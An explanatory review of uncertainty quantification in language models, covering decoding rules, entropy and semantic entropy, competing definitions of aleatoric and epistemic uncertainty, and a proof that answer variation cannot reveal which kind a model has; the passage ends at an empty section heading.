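# Uncertainty in multi-stage language-model generation: where it arises, how it is scored and how the scores are tested

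## How a language model produces an answer, and what an uncertainty score is

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) assigns a model's output a number that should show how likely the output is to be wrong or unreliable. Statisticians and weather forecasters did this for their predictions long before language models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it urgent because they produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. With a good score, a chatbot could withhold a doubtful answer, look the matter up or pass the question to a person. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) mentions a robot that would stop and ask for human guidance.

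Researchers developed many of the older uncertainty methods on classifiers, models that choose from a fixed list of labels. A classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand kinds gives each kind one probability for each photograph, and those probabilities show how uncertain it is. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a language model instead produces a new distribution at every step of writing, and that the space of possible texts is open-ended. Even the task (translate, summarise, answer) depends on how the user words the request.

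### From prompt to answer

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the example of a person who wants to know the capital of Scotland. The text that this person gives the model is the prompt. It might be "What is the capital of Scotland?", "Which city serves as the capital of Scotland?" or just "capital scotland". The intention is the same each time, but the model receives a different input, which can lead to a different answer.

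Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes them using its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed while it answers. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the text so far. These probabilities are called the token-level distribution. Suppose the reply so far is "The capital of Scotland is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The probabilities, invented for this example, might be 0.70 for "Edinburgh", 0.20 for "Glasgow", 0.08 for "Stirling" and 0.02 for "Perth". Nothing up to this point is random, so the same text and weights give the same four probabilities, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

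Chance comes in with decoding, the rule that turns these distributions into text. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token every time. Plain sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so that one run in five would name Glasgow. Temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw: the software divides the model's raw scores by a number *t* before converting them to probabilities, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescaling so that they again sum to one. A *t* below 1 favours the likely tokens and a *t* above 1 flattens the differences. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* likeliest tokens and rescales. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*. Applied to the Scottish example, the rules give these chances of each token appearing:

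| Decoding rule | Edinburgh | Glasgow | Stirling | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |

People use sampling rules that sometimes pick Glasgow because always chasing high probability works badly for open-ended writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, showed this with GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards. Searching for the most probable continuation led to endless repetition, while sampling from the full distribution led to gibberish. The paper attributes the gibberish to a tail of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together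 turn up too often. Sampling from only the *k* most probable tokens cuts off the tail, but a fixed *k* suits few contexts, because a small *k* makes the text bland where hundreds of words would do, and a large *k* lets in wrong words where only one would do. In nucleus sampling, the number of tokens kept varies with the distribution.

Each token the rule picks is added to the text, and the model computes the next distribution from the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. An early token such as "Glasgow" also affects the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Holtzman's group found, for example, that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated.

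Many current models also write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. The trace becomes part of the context, so the probabilities for the final answer depend on the trace. If a trace concludes that the answer is Glasgow, the model may then put nearly all its probability on that word. Every run can therefore give its own answer a high probability even when the runs disagree with one another. Agreement between runs can also mislead. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Origins of Stochasticity* that runs with the same final answer can still differ in their reasoning and contradict themselves.

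Herbold and Lemmerich add one more stage, in which a person or another model reads and interprets the answer. They conclude that anyone who analyses uncertainty has to state which parts of the process they held fixed and which they let vary. Sampling ten answers to one prompt and greedily decoding one answer to each of ten wordings of it vary different parts of the process, so there is no reason to expect the same uncertainty score from both.

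### Entropy and semantic classes

Most scores that measure variation are based on entropy, which describes how spread out a probability distribution is. Entropy is *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, the sum of each outcome's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign changed. With natural logarithms, two outcomes at 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, and the entropy is zero when one outcome is certain.

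The four Scottish tokens have an entropy of 0.85. Setting the temperature to 0.5 reduces it to 0.33, even though the prompt and the weights stay the same. Herbold and Lemmerich say that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. An entropy is therefore hard to interpret without its decoding settings.

Language models pose a further problem because they can word the same answer in different ways. An image classifier's classes are mutually exclusive, but "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer to a question about France. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed computing entropy over meanings. In its worked example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, and the entropy over these three strings is 0.94. The first two belong to one semantic class, a group of differently worded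 answers with the same meaning. Merging them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", all three meanings would differ and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same class if each entails the other, and they use a smaller language model to check this for each pair compared. The comparison includes the question because "Paris" asserts nothing by itself and is equivalent to the full sentence only as a reply. To test the procedure, they labelled 300 generated answers by hand. The procedure matched their labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages of text.

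That is good, but problems remain, and some of them are not errors in the ordinary sense. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The procedure treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer as unreliable, though either would have satisfied a reader who wanted the year. How finely to separate meanings depends on what the asker needs, which an entailment model cannot determine from the two sentences.

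### The two textbook kinds of uncertainty

Entropy measures the amount of uncertainty, but machine-learning theory has also long distinguished two kinds of uncertainty by their source. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces them with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. They can settle the second question with a dictionary (it means head), but no amount of study will settle the first before the coin lands.

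Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and textbooks call it irreducible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and more information can reduce it. For language models, Shorinwa and colleagues give "What will the temperature be tomorrow?" as an aleatoric case, since no amount of training text determines tomorrow's weather. Their epistemic case is the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 6. The correct digit is 5, and a better-informed model would get it right.

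Practitioners wanted to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty because they expected the distinction to help them decide what to do next. If the uncertainty is epistemic, more training data, fine-tuning on the subject or access to a search engine should help. If it is aleatoric, money spent on these would be wasted, and the honest course is to report several possibilities or leave the matter open. The same reasoning supports active learning, in which a system picks the training examples that would teach it most. It should request labels for cases where it lacks knowledge rather than cases where the outcomes are noisy. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also cite a weather example, in which one forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, while another's estimate of 20% may be uncertain for lack of data. Only the second forecaster would gain much from more observations.

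Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty is useful when a system can choose between answering, abstaining and learning more. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that a decision-maker who can neither refuse nor wait may have no reason to care where the uncertainty came from. Using the distinction also requires being able to tell the two kinds apart, and researchers do not agree on how to define them for language models.

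### Spread, confidence and correctness

The word "uncertainty" is also ambiguous about whether a score describes a question or one particular answer to it. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin and Trivedi, 2023) reserves "uncertainty" for the dispersion of the possible answers to a fixed input, and uses "confidence" for a particular answer. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the first as *U*(*x*), which depends only on the question *x*, and the second as *C*(*x*, *s*), which depends on both the question and one generated answer *s*. Much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably, which does no harm in easy cases.

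However, more spread does not always mean less confidence in the answer. Suppose that for one question a model gives its best answer probability 0.6 and forty other answers 0.01 each, while for another question it gives two answers 0.5 each. The first distribution has an entropy of 2.15 nats and the second 0.69, so the first has about three times the spread, yet its best answer has the higher confidence. When answers are sampled, low confidence can also occur with little spread. If a model puts 0.95 on "Edinburgh", about one run in twenty will still return another answer, such as "Glasgow", in which the model's confidence is at most 0.05.

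Correctness is separate from both, because it depends on the world as well as on the model. Shorinwa and colleagues show a chatbot answering a question about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. When the user asks how sure it is, it claims to be "100% confident", but the answer fails a fact-check. Sampling more answers does not solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They state that the method does not guarantee truth where a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it.

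In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. For each question that a model got wrong under greedy decoding, they drew fifteen more samples at temperature 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the greedy answer. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. These models date from 2024, and the trend may be different in today's systems. If the trend holds, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be ones that repeated sampling cannot reveal.

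Tan and colleagues then tested detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low AUROC on self-consistent errors follows almost from their definition, since they are exactly the errors where the answers don't vary. Other kinds of methods also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. The AUROC of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was between 0.06 and 0.14 lower even on the dataset that supplied its training examples. A second model helps somewhat, because only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently.

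### No true value to test against

An uncertainty score can't be checked against a more accurate reference, as a thermometer can. If a model gives an answer 80% confidence, learning whether the answer is right doesn't show whether 80% was the proper figure. One can collect many answers with that figure and count how many are right, but the count doesn't show whether the figure was proper for any single answer. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of current methods, states more generally that no one can observe the "true uncertainty" a model should express, so researchers assume that high uncertainty should go with low correctness and test for that relation instead.

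Researchers usually test whether an uncertainty score predicts that an answer is correct, but they can also test it against other targets. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sorts methods by four targets: whether the answer is correct, whether the supplied documents support it, whether the question was underspecified, and whether the model's own signals, such as its stated confidence and the agreement among its samples, fail to match. Testing against correctness requires a procedure that labels each answer right or wrong, such as measuring word overlap with a reference answer or having another language model judge it, and these procedures sometimes mislabel answers.

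Even with perfect labels the substitute fits loosely. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*

According to a 2026 paper, a model answering TriviaQA questions may have memorised a fact or a distortion of it, and may be highly confident either way. When the model has memorised an error, a score that accurately reflects the narrow spread of its answers will count as a failure. But the paper's conclusion that uncertainty and correctness are "largely independent" on TriviaQA is too strong. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.79 across five datasets, including TriviaQA, in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues found that it performed strongly on TriviaQA where the errors varied.

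An uncertainty score can also be high when the model's answers are correct. Asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, a model may answer in one run that nothing happens and in another that the seeds pass through the digestive system. Both answers are true, but if the clustering puts them in separate semantic classes, the entropy rises. A test of the score against correctness then penalizes the high entropy, even though it reflects real variation in the answers.

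## Why researchers disagree about what the two kinds of uncertainty are

A researcher needs an exact definition to compute either kind of uncertainty, and researchers have published several that contradict one another. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) collect seven in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, a position paper that argues against dividing a chatbot's uncertainty in two.

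| Term | What it means under this definition |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | How many models the learner still thinks could fit the data |
| Epistemic | How much those models disagree in their predictions |
| Epistemic | How far the input lies from the training examples |
| Epistemic | Whatever is left of the total after subtracting the aleatoric part |
| Aleatoric | The error that the best model of the chosen type would still make with infinite data |
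| Aleatoric | The true variation of the outcome for a given input, excluding errors due to an overly simple model |
| Both | Labels by which practitioners say which uncertainty they intend to reduce |

### A coin with two possible biases

Kirchhof and colleagues show the conflict with a learner that has to estimate θ, the probability that an outcome is 1 rather than 0. Suppose the outcome 1 is a coin landing heads, and the learner knows that the coin has the same face on both sides but doesn't know which face. Then θ must be either 0 or 1, and the learner considers both equally likely. The conflict is over whether the learner's epistemic uncertainty is high or low.

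If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining models, it is as high as it can be, because one model is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails. If it means the number of models left, it is nearly minimal, because the learner began with every probability of heads between 0 and 1 and has ruled out all but two. Definitions based on distance from the training data give no fixed answer, because the score depends on how much of that data lay near this input compared with other inputs.

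Both definite answers have some merit. A single toss would settle the matter, so the learner has a great deal to gain from its next observation, and disagreement reflects this. A learner with no idea of θ would gain much less from one toss, yet it knows less about the coin, and counting reflects that lack of knowledge.

### Splitting entropy into two parts

The disagreement definition underlies the formula that many papers use. It requires several models that all fit the training data, or several plausible settings of one model's weights. Researchers often train five or ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights, which makes a deep ensemble. For any input,

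entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right, and it serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the total minus the average entropy, and it serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all the models predict the same thing, and it grows as their predictions differ more.

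Suppose one model of the coin gives heads a probability of 0 and another gives it a probability of 1. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of log 2. Each model alone has an entropy of 0, so the split is 0 + log 2 and all the uncertainty is epistemic. If both models instead predict 0.5, the average prediction and its entropy are unchanged, but each model's own entropy is now log 2. The split is then log 2 + 0, and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. The table gives these cases and two more in bits (logarithms to base 2), so log 2 equals 1.

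| Probabilities of heads that the learner considers equally plausible | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The average prediction is the same in all four rows, so a forecast of 50% does not show which row it came from.

Critics object to the last row. A uniform belief over θ is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, yet its epistemic uncertainty under the formula is only 0.28. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that a learner who has narrowed θ down to 0 or 1 must know more than one who knows nothing, yet gets the higher score. They accept the mathematics and conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. They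 also compare two uniform beliefs of equal width. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.04 for the belief from 0.3 to 0.7 and about twice that, 0.08, for the belief from 0.45 to 0.85, although the learner seems equally well informed in both cases.

Wimmer and colleagues propose axioms that a better measure should satisfy. Kirchhof and colleagues take these to imply that the 0-or-1 belief has almost no epistemic uncertainty, but the axioms don't imply this. One sets the measure to zero when the learner is sure of a single θ, and another makes it maximal for the uniform belief. These two axioms leave the measure open for every other belief. A third, in its weaker form, says that the measure must not fall when a belief spreads out further around the same mean. Replacing each θ in the uniform belief by 1 with probability θ, and by 0 otherwise, is such a spread, and it produces the 0-or-1 belief. Read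 literally, the axioms therefore give the 0-or-1 belief as much epistemic uncertainty as complete ignorance. The definitions still conflict, because two remaining models are very few on any count, but the case for counting models rests here more on intuition than on a worked-out formula.

The aleatoric half of the formula has a problem too. If it measures something irreducible, more training data should not shrink it. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard datasets, using deep ensembles and a second method that approximates the plausible weights around one trained network. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data grew. This happens because the formula averages over the models that are plausible given the training data. With little data, the noise level is itself uncertain,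 and that uncertainty affects the aleatoric estimate.

For language models, the formula is also hard to compute. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that mutual information between the output and the weights has no tractable estimator for models of this size. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* adds that the weights are often inaccessible. Researchers who report an "epistemic" score for a language model are therefore usually reporting a substitute, which may not match the definition.

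### Whether error from a too simple model is irreducible

The two aleatoric definitions in the list of seven are similar, but they give different results when the model is too simple for its data. Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line fitted to points that follow a curve. For example, suppose that *y* is exactly *x*², with no noise, and that *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight line is then flat, at a height of one third, and its mean squared error is 4/45, or about 0.09. Collecting more points will not reduce that error, but adding an *x*² term to the model will remove it.

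Statisticians call this leftover error model bias. One school defines aleatoric uncertainty by the best model within the chosen class, so it counts the 0.09 as aleatoric, because no amount of data will get a straight line below it. Some theorists reach the same conclusion from the axiom that all epistemic uncertainty must vanish as the sample grows to infinity. This error doesn't vanish, so it can't be epistemic. The other school defines aleatoric uncertainty by the data alone. Each *x* has exactly one *y*, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the 0.09 comes from the model. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman for the point that choosing a stronger class of models can also reduce uncertainty.

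Researchers agree on the size of the error, but what they call it can affect what people do about it. A practitioner who reads "aleatoric" as "not worth spending money on" will keep the straight line. The label also changes how much uncertainty counts as epistemic in several frameworks, which define epistemic uncertainty as the total minus the aleatoric part.

Changing the inputs can move the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, just as changing the model can. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* gives an example in which two classes overlap on one feature but separate when a second is added. The uncertainty caused by the overlap is aleatoric if only the first feature is available, but epistemic if the second can also be measured. On this account, the labels have meaning only once the inputs, outputs and candidate models are fixed.

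Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue in their position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that the bias also corrupts the estimates themselves. They work with regression, where the model predicts a number and uncertainty is measured by variance instead of entropy. Aleatoric uncertainty is estimated as the average of the variances that the ensemble members predict, and epistemic uncertainty as the variance between their mean predictions. A network that learns its own noise level can't separate noise from its own systematic error, so its noise estimate includes both.

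Their demonstration uses an artificial curve with two regions. On the left, the curve oscillates rapidly and has almost no noise, so a good method should give high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. On the right, the curve is simple and the noise is large. A deep ensemble gave the opposite of the correct result on the left. Its members had all failed to learn the oscillations, so it overestimated the noise, which is the aleatoric part. They had failed in similar ways, so they disagreed little, and the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was low.

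Jiménez and colleagues also argue that ensembles miss part of the variance. A trained model depends on random choices made in training, such as the starting weights, and on which data were sampled. The members of a deep ensemble share one dataset, so their disagreement reflects only the random choices. To get a reference value, the researchers drew 20 fresh datasets from the artificial curve and trained 10 networks on each. These networks varied more than the ensemble had indicated, and the other methods tested also gave estimates below their references. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. The evidence comes from small regression problems, where researchers can draw new datasets at will. Retraining a large language model 200 times to get an equivalent reference is impractical, so the size of the shortfall for such a model is unknown.

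### How closely the two estimates agree

If the formula separated two different things, the two numbers should often differ. For example, an ambiguous but familiar photograph should score high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this on image classifiers in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and trained them on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, and on the smaller CIFAR-10, using five random seeds for the main results. The formula applies to twelve of the methods, because they produce a distribution over possible predictions.

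For those twelve methods, the researchers computed the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if the images fall in the same order under both and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Kirchhof and colleagues, who share an author with this study, give the range as 0.8 to 0.999. They also report that the aleatoric estimates worked about as well as the epistemic ones for recognising unfamiliar images, and that the epistemic estimates worked about as well as the aleatoric ones for predicting disagreement among human labellers.

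The two kinds of uncertainty may actually be correlated in these photographs. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so a classifier has also trained on fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues took the entropy of the labels that several people had given each image as the true aleatoric uncertainty, and correlated it with the models' epistemic estimates from a second decomposition formula. The correlation was at most 0.45, which they regard as the amount that the dataset makes unavoidable. Most of the observed correlation would then come from the formulas.

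They also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary classifier and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. It therefore seems possible to measure two different things with two different methods. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because the Mahalanobis method had trained on the same kind and severity of image corruption that was used as the test of unfamiliarity. Its advantage over other methods vanished at the next level of severity.

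These results come from classifiers with a fixed list of labels, trained to convergence on plenty of data, and the correlations might be lower where data is scarce. The values 0.78 and 0.99 are therefore not findings about language models. But anyone who reports separate aleatoric and epistemic scores for a language model should still show that the two scores rank the questions differently.

### How the labels change in a conversation

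An image classifier has only the photograph it is given, whereas a chatbot can ask the user for more information. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. Release dates differ between countries, so the question has several possible answers, and no amount of training would tell the model which country the user means. By the textbook definition, this uncertainty is aleatoric. But the model could ask "In which country?", and the reply would remove the uncertainty, which makes it epistemic.

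A defender of the textbook view can answer that the follow-up question changes the input. The uncertainty of the original text does not change, and the lower uncertainty belongs to a longer text that includes the user's reply. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find the opposite one equally defensible, because a model that can ask questions already has a way to reduce the uncertainty at the first message. They adapt an argument about engineering models from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009). In that argument, uncertainty is epistemic while the modeller still sees a way to reduce it, becomes aleatoric when the modeller stops looking for one, and becomes epistemic again if a new way turns up. For a chatbot, the new way could be another question to ask or access to a search tool.

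Such cases are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a count in which 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, were ambiguous.

Papers on language models do not agree on which uncertainty is epistemic and which is aleatoric. Herbold and Lemmerich suggest that unclear goals behind a prompt could be a source of epistemic uncertainty, while Ou and colleagues describe uncertainty from variation in prompting as aleatoric. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts adding worked examples to a prompt as reducing epistemic uncertainty, so it does not treat the longer prompt as a new problem with its own separate uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) departs furthest from the textbook definitions. It classifies a wrong answer as an epistemic error if the model stated it confidently, and as an aleatoric error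 if the model hedged or admitted that it didn't know. Admitted ignorance is the standard textbook example of epistemic uncertainty, so a result labelled "aleatoric" in one of these papers may concern what another would call epistemic.

Some researchers have responded by giving up the distinction. Herbold and Lemmerich drop it because they find it often unclear and, for many practical purposes, irrelevant. They note that papers that separate the two kinds of uncertainty generally compute the underlying probabilities the same way for both. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) replaces the distinction with three sources of uncertainty: ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and random decoding. Ou and colleagues call the split "too crude" but accept that it may serve as a conceptual foundation.

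### The case for keeping the distinction

Kirchhof and colleagues include a counter-position in their paper and agree with much of it. According to this position, the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" quickly convey what a method is for and remain useful in training, above all for choosing which data to collect. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, which makes largely the same argument, also supports keeping the terms. It recommends that researchers define them each time and state which task the estimate should help with.

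Data collection is the strongest case because it settles what "reducible" means. Suppose a developer can pay experts to answer 1,000 questions for a model to train on. It is worth paying for answers about obscure but settled facts, but not for answers that depend on something the asker left out. The model can't ask for clarification and the developer isn't changing the model's design, so the developer can only buy another answer. The puzzles about conversation and model bias both arose from not stating which actions were available.

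This is close to what Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen recommend. They treat the label as a modeller's judgement about whether more data or a better model could reduce an uncertainty, and they consider such labels useful in practice. Under their definition, the error of the straight line is epistemic for someone willing to try a curve and aleatoric for someone who isn't, and neither is mistaken. Engineers still use the distinction. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, call accurate modelling of both types critical for judging whether structures are reliable, while recognising that the two often interact. A reactor-safety report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States mentions a more relaxed view among risk analysts, that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it does not affect the insights relevant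 to a decision.

A definition can be sensible and still be hard to estimate well. If the epistemic score ranks questions in almost the same order as the aleatoric score, the developer who buys answers to the questions with the highest epistemic scores will also buy answers to many that are merely ambiguous. The correlations between the two scores in image classifiers are therefore a more serious problem for this use than the conflict between definitions.

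Some evidence from language models supports the other side. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several datasets and examined the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, where the model appeared most confident. Among these, wrong answers still had significantly higher epistemic scores than right ones. The two scores must therefore differ on confident errors, which repeated sampling misses. The gap between right and wrong answers narrowed as the aleatoric score rose, so the epistemic score adds less when the aleatoric score is already high. The result supports using both scores to catch errors, but it does not establish that the epistemic score measures missing knowledge, because a score can predict errors without identifying their cause.

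## Why a model's answers cannot show which kind of uncertainty it has

Sampling many answers to a question shows how much they vary, but Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this variation alone cannot show whether the model lacks knowledge or the question has several right answers. They compare two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors. A model that divides its probability among three answers to the first question is missing a fact, but one that does the same for the second may have no gap in its knowledge.

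### Uncertainty as distance from the truth

The argument uses two probability distributions over semantic classes. The model's distribution, *p*, gives the chance that a sampled answer falls in each class. The true distribution, *p\**, puts all its probability on one class if only one answer is right, and otherwise divides it among the right answers. Tomov and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy −Σ *p\**(*y*) log *p*(*y*), which is large when the model gives little probability to answers that are often true. It splits exactly into two parts:

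cross-entropy of *p\** and *p* = *H*(*p\**) + KL(*p\** ‖ *p*).

The entropy *H*(*p\**) is the aleatoric part, and it depends only on the question. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ *p\**(*y*) log(*p\**(*y*)/*p*(*y*)), is the epistemic part. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's true probability to the model's probability, weighted by the true probability. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit, because a model can give a true answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

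One question in their data asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimate the true probabilities from how often Wikipedia states each fact, which gives 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. If a model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.63 nats, the epistemic part 0.20 and the total 0.83.

Tomov and colleagues assume the model is flexible enough to represent *p\**, so that better training could remove the whole divergence. In the dispute over model bias, they therefore side with those who count the error of an overly simple model as epistemic.

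### When only one answer is right

Researchers usually test uncertainty scores on trivia questions with a single correct answer. Aleatoric uncertainty is then zero, and the sum in the KL divergence has only one term, so epistemic uncertainty equals −log *p*(*y\**), where *y\** is the right answer. Epistemic uncertainty is 0.11 for a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 for one that gives it a probability of 0.1.

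High entropy forces epistemic uncertainty up, because when probability is widely spread, no single answer can have much of it, including the right one. For example, with four possible answers and an entropy of at least 1 nat, no answer can have a probability above about 0.67, so epistemic uncertainty is at least −log 0.67, or about 0.40, whichever answer is right.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. An entropy of 0.33 or less means that one answer has a probability of about 0.9 or more. If that answer is right, epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.11. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.1, and epistemic uncertainty is at least 2.30. Entropy doesn't distinguish the two cases, but the model's average loss limits how often the second case can happen, because the loss on a question, −log *p*(*y\**), equals the epistemic uncertainty.

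Suppose the average loss is 0.3 and 70% of the model's predictions have an entropy this low. Each confident error adds at least 2.30 to the total loss, so confident errors can occur on at most 0.3/2.30, or 13%, of all questions. That is 19% of the confident predictions, so at least 81% of those predictions must be right. If the average loss on a harder set of questions were 2, the same calculation would guarantee nothing. The guarantee applies to a set of questions as a whole and doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so the self-consistent errors described earlier can still occur.

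These two results explain why entropy predicts errors on ordinary trivia benchmarks. Both depend on knowing in advance that each question has a single right answer.

### When several answers may be right

Without that knowledge, the same *p* is compatible with very different amounts of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows three cases consistent with these probabilities, with uncertainty in nats.

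| True distribution *p\** | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model's distribution and its entropy are identical in all three rows. No calculation that starts from *p* can tell the rows apart.

The general proof starts with any *p* over *K* answers. If the truth equals *p*, epistemic uncertainty is zero. The probabilities in *p* add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/*K*. If only this least likely answer is right, epistemic uncertainty is at least −log(1/*K*), which is log *K*. Any score computed from *p*, such as entropy, semantic entropy or the probability of the most likely answer, has the same value in both cases. Drawing more samples doesn't help, since it only improves the estimate of *p*.

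Tomov and colleagues point out that a question's ambiguity is an obstacle only when we don't know how ambiguous the question is. If we know that two answers are equally right, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.51, while one that gives them 0.5 each has none. Here the model with lower entropy has more epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the pattern on trivia questions.

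The proof is a worst-case result, so it shows that a score can be misleading but not how often that happens. If nearly all of a system's users ask questions with one answer, entropy will still be informative on average. Tomov and colleagues therefore also measured the scores on ambiguous questions, where they often did little better than chance.

Under their definition, a model that answers "Elsa" with probability 0.99 and "Anna" with 0.01 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89 on the *Frozen* question, even though every answer it gives is correct. This distance matters to someone checking whether a model represents the full range of treatments for a disease, but not to someone who wants to know whether to trust the answer.

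### Ensembles and the Bayesian reply

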